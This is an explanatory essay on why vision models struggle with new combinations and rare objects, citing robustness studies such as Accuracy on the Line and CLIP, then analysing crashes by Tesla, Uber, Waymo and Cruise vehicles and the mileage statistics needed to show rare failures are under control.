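Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that a model needs this structure under certain conditions. They consider a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on top of a fixed network. If the classifier has to label every combination of attributes correctly, and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it trained on, then each representation must be a sum of one component per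 attribute. Changing one attribute must also move the representation at right angles to a change in any other. For example, turning a square from red to blue would bring it no closer to the boundary between squares and circles. The proof covers attributes with two values each, and the researchers acknowledge that requiring identical probabilities is an idealisation.

They then measured how close existing models come, including CLIP, the related SigLIP, and the DINO family up to DINOv3. Adding up the parts accounted for 40 to 60% of the relevant variation in the models' representations, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Models with higher scores also did better on unseen combinations. This is only a correlation, and a better model might score higher on both for other reasons. Still, recent models have only part of the structure that reliable recombination would require.

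### Five thousand vision models

Some studies find that vision models recognise new combinations of familiar attributes almost perfectly, and others find that they fail. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) show that the results depend a lot on how closely the test pictures resemble the training pictures. They count how many attributes a test picture shares with its nearest neighbour in the training data. If a network must recognise a small blue cube after training on small red cubes, the count is two. If no training picture combines any two of "small", "blue" and "cube", the count is one, and the test is harder. A network that has merged size and shape into a single feature for "small cube" can pass the first test but not the second.

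The researchers trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets of mostly simple or computer-generated objects. Almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations of attributes, but none handled attribute values that were missing from training altogether. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with the number of attributes a test picture shared with a training picture. On two of the datasets, most models scored close to 100% when the pictures shared at least two attributes, but scored poorly when they shared only one. Training for up to 240 times as many steps made little difference.

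Camposampiero and colleagues found that models first trained on ImageNet generally did worse than models trained from scratch, whereas *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* found that earlier training helped. A possible reason is that the first study then adjusted the models' weights for the new task, which may have overwritten useful features, while the second kept the weights frozen.

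The most successful designs used a separate network for each attribute, but this makes a model several times larger. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore propose Attribute Invariant Networks, which have a separate first layer for each attribute and share nearly everything else. An error in naming the colour changes the colour layer and the shared layers but not the first layer for shape, so learning about colour interferes less with learning about shape. The table gives the percentage of test pictures for which each design named every attribute correctly.

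| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN (shapes from reasoning puzzles) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D (cars from different angles) | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR (blocks, balls and cylinders) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| Extra parameters | None | 6.4 to 16% | 300 to 600% |

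Across all six datasets, the new design scored an average of 23.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network. This is a large improvement for a small change in architecture, and the models still train on a standard cross-entropy loss. However, the design requires a list of attributes and a label for each one in every training picture. This is practical for pictures of coloured blocks, but no such list exists for street scenes.

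### Accuracy on the line

Researchers usually cannot control which combinations appear in training when they use ordinary photographs, so they test models on photographs from a different source. The reference point is usually ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes. ImageNetV2 is a second test set for the same classes, which its creators collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. People do about equally well on both test sets, but most models trained on ImageNet score about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2. ObjectNet is a harder test with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

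Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. On many datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a line:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

Here a and b are constants for a given pair of datasets, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. The fit was nearly as good for satellite images taken in later years than the training images. Older methods, such as copying the label of the most similar training image, fell on the same line as deep networks.

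Models that score higher on familiar images also tend to score higher on unfamiliar ones, and the two accuracies fall close to a straight line. This regularity suggests that higher scores do not come mainly from shortcuts peculiar to one dataset. But models are still less accurate on the unfamiliar images, and more data of the same kind does not raise their accuracy there above what the line predicts. Miller and colleagues trained networks on between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10, and those trained on more data were more accurate on both kinds of image but stayed on the same line.

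Under some shifts, accuracy on familiar images does not reliably predict accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In one dataset, models must detect cancer in tissue samples, and the shifted test uses samples from a new hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. This is an example of what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification.

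### Robustness above the line

A model can do better on shifted data simply because it is better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate this from robustness proper. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is its ordinary accuracy, acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted data, and β is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. Suppose model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. If the line predicts 70% for A and 80% for B, then A has an effective robustness of 5 points and B has −4, although B is more accurate on both tests.

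Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used techniques meant to make them more robust. Most of these techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, meaning that accuracy on the shifted images was no higher than expected from the model's standard accuracy. Robustness to artificial noise or blur poorly predicted robustness on real photographs. Adversarial training made models more consistent across neighbouring video frames than expected from their standard accuracy, but often lowered their overall accuracy.

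Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On new datasets, the best of the highly accurate models scored one or two points above the line, meaning the accuracy predicted from their standard test scores. Size alone was not enough, since of two models trained on the same 300 million images, one scored 1.1 points above the line and the other scored 0.2 points below it.

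### How CLIP rose above the line

OpenAI's CLIP produced a much larger gain. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Training moves each image's representation closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana", one for each class, and picks the closest, so it needs no training on ImageNet's own examples. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that classifying images this way reduced the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted images by up to 75%.

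The same researchers then fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had previously taken the field about three years. Average accuracy on shifted data fell slightly. It rose on ImageNetV2 but dropped by 3.8 points on ObjectNet and by 4.7 points on drawings and other artistic renditions. This gives some support to Chollet's claim that optimising for one skill sacrifices generality, though the loss was small. A developer who looked only at the ImageNet score would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved in general.

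CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so it was not obvious what had made it robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, its source, the use of captions in training, the use of phrases in testing, and the loss function.

To test the effect of captions, the researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the pictures with their captions and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. Both models fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. The researchers also trained a model almost without language on 15 million Flickr images from a collection called YFCC. It learned first from the images alone, then from class labels that the researchers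 assigned by searching the captions for class names. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet, while a CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9%. The two were about equally far above the line.

Changing the test phrases had no useful effect in over a hundred experiments, and other models trained on ImageNet with similar loss functions showed little or no effective robustness. Earlier work had ruled out dataset size, since training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. The remaining explanation was the source of the images. Captions helped only indirectly, by letting OpenAI collect varied images without labelling them consistently.

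The experiments are strong evidence that the choice of images matters most. It is plausible that their variety is the reason, but this is less directly supported because Fang and colleagues did not measure variety separately. Much of ImageNet also comes from Flickr, so the difference must come from how people selected the pictures, not just from which website supplied them.

CLIP's robustness has clear limits. It scored 88% on handwritten digits, worse than a simple linear classifier working on the raw pixels. The researchers found almost nothing resembling those digits in its training data. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation, and that it handles many more kinds of picture mainly because it has trained on them. It could also be close to guessing on unusual tasks, such as judging the distance to the nearest car in a photograph. *Benchmarking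 Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found improvements on natural shifts too, but on its other tests CLIP models were generally no more robust than standard ones.

### What an average can hide

The later paper *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels, together with many irrelevant features, can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. Memorising the wrong labels lowers the training loss, and irrelevant features help a network memorise them.

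A high average score can also hide groups of examples on which the models that score best on familiar data do worst. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups in shifted data in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting and applied them to data from another. MIT reports that with chest X-rays, some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second, although their average there was high.

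A search through thousands of models might turn up some failures by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues respond in part by reporting that the examples they found form meaningful groups. Their result matters for corner cases because rare scenes contribute little to an average. A model's average accuracy can stay on the line, or rise above it, while its accuracy on those scenes falls.

### The price of a rare object

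CLIP can name objects that its developers never chose as classes, but Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* that most of these objects already appeared in its training data. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly types of object, from 27 common tests and counted how many images in five training collections showed each one. An image counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and a separate model also found it in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, made up of ten versions of CLIP and 24 image generators.

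Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training images)

Each further gain of the same size therefore requires ten times as many images in total. Suppose that a model recognises an object 30% of the time after training on 100 images of it, and that b is 10 percentage points. Reaching 40% takes 1,000 images, 50% takes 10,000 and 60% takes 100,000. The first gain requires 900 additional images and the third requires 90,000.

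Developers must gather far more images if they collect them at random. If those first 100 pictures came from a collection of 400 million, finding 1,000 would take about 4 billion images, and finding 10,000 would take 40 billion. Collecting from a different website is unlikely to help much, because concepts that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in the others. More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets.

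Models might do better on common objects because rare ones are harder to recognise, or because the training data contains near-copies of the test pictures of common ones. To test the second explanation, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test pictures from a collection of 200 million. Accuracy fell considerably, but models still did better on more common concepts. The same trend held for models trained on 30 million artificial images with a very different mix of concepts. If difficulty were the whole explanation, changing which concepts were common should have broken the trend.

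Udandarao and colleagues built "Let It Wag!", a test set of 130,000 pictures of 290 rare concepts such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports that these concepts appear about 1,096 times each on average in LAION-400M, which is fewer than three images in a million. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on this set than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for models with higher ImageNet scores. Researchers were still using the test in 2026, but the 20-point gap was measured on models from 2024 or earlier and may be smaller for the best current ones.

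Failing to name an unfamiliar object such as a wormsnake is not a failure of systematic generalisation. The stronger criticism is that vision models learn less efficiently from examples than people do. In a test by CLIP's developers, five people named breeds of cat and dog with 54% accuracy on average, and with 76% after studying one picture of each breed. Almost all of the gain came from pictures they had been unsure about. CLIP scored 93.5% on the same test without additional examples, but it had trained on 400 million captioned images.

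### New combinations of common objects

If CLIP could treat a new picture as an arrangement of familiar objects, it would not need examples of every arrangement. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues tested this ability on real photographs in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025). They searched two standard collections for pictures whose objects had each appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. The model then had to find the right picture for a caption, or the right caption for a picture.

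The CLIP models did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones when searching for pictures, and slightly worse, but still well, when searching for captions. This held for several designs and for training sets of very different sizes. These results are good evidence against the claim that a network can only recognise scenes it has trained on, and they seem to contradict the large drops in performance on coloured shapes.

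The tasks differ, however, because a mug and a dog occupy different parts of a picture, while a colour and a shape belong to the same object. A model can also often find the right photograph by checking which objects are present, without working out how they are related. This check would not distinguish a cat on a person from a person on a cat, the kind of difference that concerned Fodor and Pylyshyn. Wiedemer and colleagues expect that assigning attributes to the right object among several may be less predictable. Their definition of a new combination is also fairly lenient, since a picture with three or more objects can count as new even if every pair of them appeared together in training.

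The models were limited by how often each object had appeared in the training data. Performance on new combinations rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the geometric mean of the objects' counts. For two objects with counts f₁ and f₂, the geometric mean is √(f₁ × f₂), so multiplying either count by ten has the same predicted effect. If one object appears in a million training pictures and the other in 100, that means adding 9 million pictures of the common object or 900 of the rare one. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore recommend balancing how often objects appear in the training data.

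## How do rare scenes defeat a driving system?

A car with an accurate vision network can still crash in a rare scene, because recognising objects is only part of driving. Engineers traditionally divide the work into five stages, each passing its output to the next. Some newer systems merge several stages into one network, but they still have to do all five jobs.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | How a rare scene can break it |
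|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, radar echoes or laser reflections | Images and distance measurements | Glare or dust hides an object |
| Detection | Images and measurements from one moment | A list of objects, with positions and usually classes | An object fits none of the classes |
| Tracking | Lists of objects from successive moments | Each object's movement so far | One object looks like several different ones |
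| Prediction | Those movements and a map | Each object's likely future path | An object moves unlike others of its class |
| Planning | The predicted paths and the car's route | Steering and braking commands | A rule assumes a different situation |

Investigators and regulators have documented failures at every stage. Some probably involve a trained network. Others come from hand-written rules, and a badly chosen rule is not evidence of how well networks generalise.

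### Cameras in glare and fog

Overexposure, as at the tunnel exit described earlier, erases detail because each pixel in a camera image has a maximum value, commonly 255. If a white lorry would register 300 and the sky behind it 400, the camera records both as 255. Fog and dust remove information by scattering light before it reaches the lens.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, and the driver must be ready to take over. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. In October 2024, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, began investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility after reports of four crashes.

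*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) presents NHTSA's findings so far and covers nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led the company to under-report such crashes.

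In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the step that usually precedes a recall. It now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The agency has not concluded that the cars are defective, and its July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), still refers to an "alleged defect". The investigation covers every version of FSD Beta and FSD Supervised, and in the letter NHTSA asks Tesla which version was running in each crash. It also asks about "direct photon counting", a feature that Tesla said in 2025 had eliminated the problem of glare. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

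These are cases of degraded input, but the conditions are hardly rare, since the letter calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common". Glare blinds people too, but they usually notice, and a car also needs a way to detect when its input is degraded. NHTSA's questions suggest that Tesla uses a trained classifier for this. The agency asks how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust, and how often the software raised false alarms. Making the classifier more sensitive would catch more bad conditions but also cause more unnecessary warnings and braking.

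### Objects that are not on the list

A closed-set detector typically examines many regions of an image and gives each region a score for every class on its list, plus one for "background". It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(class k) = e^(s_k) / Σⱼ e^(s_j)

Suppose a detector's list of objects contains only cars and pedestrians, and a dog is crossing the road. If the dog's region scores 0 for "car", 1 for "pedestrian" and 3 for "background", the probabilities are 4%, 11% and 84%. If the detector reports only objects with a probability above 50%, it reports nothing. If the background score is −1 instead, the probability of "pedestrian" rises to 67%, and the detector reports a pedestrian.

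Training often makes a detector more likely to ignore unknown objects. *Open-set object detection* (2024) points out that an unknown object may be absent from the training data, or present but unlabelled. In the second case, standard training treats the object as background. A network trained on pictures containing unlabelled dogs therefore lowers its loss by learning to ignore dogs.

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) measured how badly the corner-case problem affects perception in 1,500 real road scenes from Germany, Singapore and China. The scenes contained 5,937 unusual objects that were in the car's path or about to enter it. Over 90% belonged to classes that common driving datasets leave out, such as dogs and pushchairs. The rest were unusual examples of familiar classes.

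The researchers scored each detector by average recall, the share of objects it finds, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely its box must fit the object. The combined score on all corner cases did not require the detector to name the object correctly. "Familiar classes" in the table means pedestrians, cyclists and common vehicles.

| Detector | Training data | Its usual test | All CODA corner cases | Familiar classes | Other classes |
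|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4% | 12.8% | 27.5% | 9.7% |
| Cascade R-CNN | SODA10M | 51.6% | 8.3% | 27.2% | Not scored |
| ORE, which can report "unknown" | SODA10M | 59.7% | 8.3% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

The best result on all corner cases was 12.8%, although RetinaNet found 23.2% of the objects when a rough fit counted as a detection. Cascade R-CNN has no score in the last column because its list contained no other classes. Even ORE, a detector designed to flag unknown objects, found very few of them.

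These low scores mostly reflect which classes the detectors were trained on. Most of the objects are traffic cones and barriers, and developers could label cones and retrain. The drop on familiar classes is more relevant to systematic generalisation, because a detector trained on cyclists should also find an unusual one. However, the change of country probably accounts for some of that drop. Li and colleagues also built most of the dataset by discarding objects that a good detector had already recognised, which made the remaining ones harder than a random sample of unusual objects.

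Li and colleagues' selection procedure was also a better detector. It groups laser measurements into solid objects without classifying them, then uses networks to remove the background and anything familiar. On the German scenes, which people had selected by hand, it found 44.9% of the large objects, compared with 8.3% for a standard detector called Faster R-CNN. This supports the earlier point that a car can locate an object without having a class for it.

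Newer "open-vocabulary" detectors search for any object that a user names. *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection* (2024) tested four of them on unusual street scenes and found them promising but not yet reliable enough for road use. The best score on one dataset was 21.2%. The measure used also penalises false alarms, so this score is not comparable with the CODA figures.

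Someone still has to name the objects that an open-vocabulary detector should look for. *UNCOVER* (2024) used a GPT model to suggest 57 extra objects that might matter in traffic, such as rubbish bins and animals, and gave the list to two open-vocabulary detectors. On a test of unexpected obstacles, UNCOVER's own detector, which looks for unknown objects in general, found up to 25% more than one of the two. On an ordinary driving dataset, though, the open-vocabulary detectors did better than a version of UNCOVER trained on different streets. These results are two years old, and current models may well do better.

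### A white trailer against a bright sky

The best-known detection failure is often described as a network mistaking a trailer for the sky. In May 2016, a lorry turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, and a Tesla Model S struck its trailer, according to *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, a report by the NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents. The Tesla's driver, who was using the company's earlier Autopilot system, died. Tesla said Autopilot had failed to perceive the white trailer against a "brightly lit sky", which would make this a case of degraded input.

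The NTSB gave a more basic explanation, which was that the system could not recognise a lorry crossing in front of the car and was not designed to. The safety magazine ISHN lists these findings. NHTSA closed its own investigation, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), without finding a defect. In a statement that Crowe quotes in The Robot Report, it said that emergency braking systems of the time were meant to prevent rear-end collisions and could not be relied on when another vehicle crossed the car's path.

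A clearer image might not have saved the driver, because Tesla had not designed the system to handle crossing traffic. The main fault was therefore a design limit outside the neural network. NHTSA's reconstruction found that the trailer should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. The NTSB criticised Tesla for letting drivers use the system on unsuitable roads. The crash is strong evidence that the system needed an attentive driver and tighter limits on where it could operate, but it does little to show that neural networks cannot recognise trailers.

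### A pedestrian with a bicycle

Tracking software estimates an object's velocity by comparing its position at two or more moments:

velocity = (later position − earlier position) / time between them

This calculation works only if the software treats both detections as the same object. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crossing. The NTSB reconstructed how the car's software classified her in the seconds before the impact.

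| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
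| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever Uber's software changed its label for the pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it. It could have predicted that she would cross the road away from a crossing only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

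The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up, but a car at that speed could still stop within about 42 metres.

When the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, another rule suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, full braking could not prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so the car began to slow gradually and sounded an alert. The safety operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the pedestrian at 39 mph.

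A person pushing a bicycle is a new combination of familiar parts, and the changing labels are the kind of error to expect from a classifier that had learned pedestrians and cyclists separately. The labels are therefore evidence of poor systematic generalisation, but they were so harmful because of rules outside the classifier. The sensors detected the woman for more than five seconds, and a tracker that kept her earlier positions could have measured her movement towards the car's lane regardless of her label.

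Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and let it brake as hard as its limits permit even when it cannot avoid a collision. Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber's own estimate covers many changes at once, so it does not show how much the tracking rule contributed.

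### A pickup towed backwards

In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was in the central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. A Waymo robotaxi came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither robotaxi had a passenger, and nobody was hurt.

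Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) is a software recall, a formal safety notice that a company resolves by changing the vehicle's software. It covered 444 vehicles running software from before 20 December 2023. The report states that this software may have incorrectly predicted a towed vehicle's motion if the vehicle stayed at an angle to the tow truck instead of following directly behind it. In a blog post, *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo attributed two collisions to this "persistent orientation mismatch".

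The cars' software was tracking a towed pickup, whose orientation was a poor guide to where it would go. A pickup under its own power generally moves in the direction its wheels point, but a towed one follows the tow truck. Waymo has not published the path its software predicted. A plausible explanation is that the software predicted the pickup would turn out of the robotaxi's lane, as a vehicle at that angle normally would.

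Of the crashes here, this is the clearest example of a new combination. Pickups and tow trucks are both common in Phoenix, and the software could have predicted the pickup's path just by recognising how the two were connected. The recall notice gives no technical cause, so the bad prediction could have come from a trained neural network, a hand-written rule or both.

The second collision also shows a risk specific to fleets. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they come across the same strange sight, while human drivers will often react differently from one another. Shared software also makes repairs quick. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and had updated every car by 12 January 2024.

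### Pulling over after a collision

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Koopman (2024) reconstructs the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, drawing on an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

The Cruise car had tracked the pedestrian as she walked across its lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, its software had predicted paths for her and another car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider whether other road users might hit each other. The other driver struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and immediate braking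 would still have avoided her. The Cruise car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

By then the software had mostly stopped recognising her as a pedestrian. It did not need to recognise her to brake, because it detected that something was in the space ahead, but it braked too late.

The Cruise car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact, then began to move again about a twentieth of a second later. Cruise had programmed its cars to stop or pull over depending on the type of collision. According to Cruise's recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software wrongly classified the impact as coming from the side, so the car tried to pull over. The software also failed to register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20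 feet*.

The car's own body had hidden much of the pedestrian from its laser sensors. One side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The car eventually stopped because a wheel was slipping. If the wheel had not slipped, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

The dragging was mainly a design error outside the network, although the hidden view was a degraded input and a pair of legs under a car is an unusual sight. The car had recently tracked a pedestrian, lost her and then hit something, which should have been reason enough to stay still until a person had checked. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation before moving would have prevented the dragging. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it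 was already pulling over.

The investigators found no ordinary hardware or software fault. Koopman concludes that engineers should consider situations that working components cannot handle, as well as components that break. Some Cruise staff had called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision. They may have been right, but the car did not need to track the pedestrian to decide to stay still.

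Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to update their collision detection software. The company reported that a car with this update would have remained stationary.

### Railway crossings

A second NHTSA investigation of FSD, opened in October 2025, concerns breaches of traffic law and covers 2.88 million Teslas. The agency had 58 reports of violations such as running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. It also planned to review how FSD behaves near railway crossings, after US senators pressed it to investigate near-collisions there. These details come from a Xinhua report republished in 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

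The evidence about railway crossings is mostly allegations from drivers and the press. In August 2026 a driver posted dashcam footage of a Tesla approaching a crossing while a train was coming. The car was running FSD v14.3.7, then the latest release, and the driver said it had failed to stop (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). It was moving at about 9 mph. According to a Chinese account of the same incident, 凤凰网's *特斯拉车主拍下惊险一幕！FSD自动驾驶时无视红灯 差点撞向火车* (2026), the car slowed briefly and then tried to cross, despite flashing lights and a loud horn, until the driver braked.

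That account also mentions a Tesla that drove through a lowered barrier without braking in California in March 2026, a similar incident in Texas a month later, and an NBC News count of more than 40 failures at crossings. It does not give the FSD version for the earlier incidents. So many reports make a real weakness likely, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how often FSD handles crossings correctly.

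These reports also do not show which stage failed. The software may not have detected the lights or the train, or it may have detected both and still planned a path across the tracks. If Tesla's training data contained very few active crossings, the barrier and signals may have been new to the network. If the network already recognised them, it may have failed to combine them with the rule that cars must wait, or the fault may lie in planning software outside the network. Tesla's internal records could settle this, since they should show what the software detected before each incident.

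## Can miles on the road show that rare failures are under control?

Calculating a failure rate requires the distance driven as well as a list of failures, such as the reports of Teslas at railway crossings. Waymo publishes both its crashes and the distance its cars have driven. By the end of June 2026, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with far fewer injury crashes than people typically have over the same distance. But between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo also recalled its cars at least five times for mistakes around school buses, floods, closed lanes and police officers directing traffic.

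### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash. If its true rate is λ fatal crashes per mile, the chance of such a clean record is about e^(−λn). Researchers usually rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is therefore given by

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

After a million miles without a crash, a fleet can claim with 95% confidence that it has at most three crashes per million miles.

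Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 3/n falls to that rate when n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet's death rate really is 20% lower than human drivers', an 80% chance of showing it takes 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling them.

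The larger figures depend heavily on assuming that driverless cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. Over 580 million miles, human drivers would have about six deaths. A fleet with a death rate 80% lower would have an 87% chance of two or fewer deaths, few enough to demonstrate an improvement. At its current pace of about 4 million miles a week, Waymo could cover that distance by early 2028.

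Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so comparing injury rates takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock's estimate falls from 11 billion miles to 161 million when the test uses reported injuries. Waymo has driven more than that, and the difference it reports is much larger than 20%.

Distance is a valuable test of corner cases because nobody has to list them. A crash in a situation that no engineer foresaw counts the same as any other, so the limit of 3/n covers unknown dangers as well as known ones. However, it covers them only in the proportions the fleet has met, and only for the roads and software that produced the record. The formula also treats crashes as independent events. Kalra and Paddock add that the human standard changes too, since the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

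### Do the surprises run out?

The claim that corner cases are infinite, and that no amount of data can therefore cover them, overlooks how often each one happens. An engineer needs to know how likely the next oddity is to be of a type the fleet has never met. There is a simple way to estimate this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next oddity is of a new type ≈ N₁ / N

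Here N is the number of oddities in the log, and N₁ is the number whose type appears only once. If a fleet has logged 10,000 oddities and 1,200 of them are the only example of their type, about 12% of the next ones will be of a new type. The estimate treats the next oddity like one removed at random from the log, which has a 1,200 in 10,000 chance of having no other of its type among the remaining 9,999.

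How fast this share falls depends on how common the different types are. Suppose that when we rank the types from most to least common, their frequencies fall as rank to the power −s, with s greater than 1. After n oddities, the fleet has probably met most types with a frequency above 1/n, which are roughly the first n^(1/s) in the ranking. The frequencies of all the later types add up to a share that shrinks as

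n^(−(s−1)/s)

| s | More data needed to halve the share of new types | Log needed to cut it from 12% to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 640,000 oddities |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 5.1 million |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 86 trillion |

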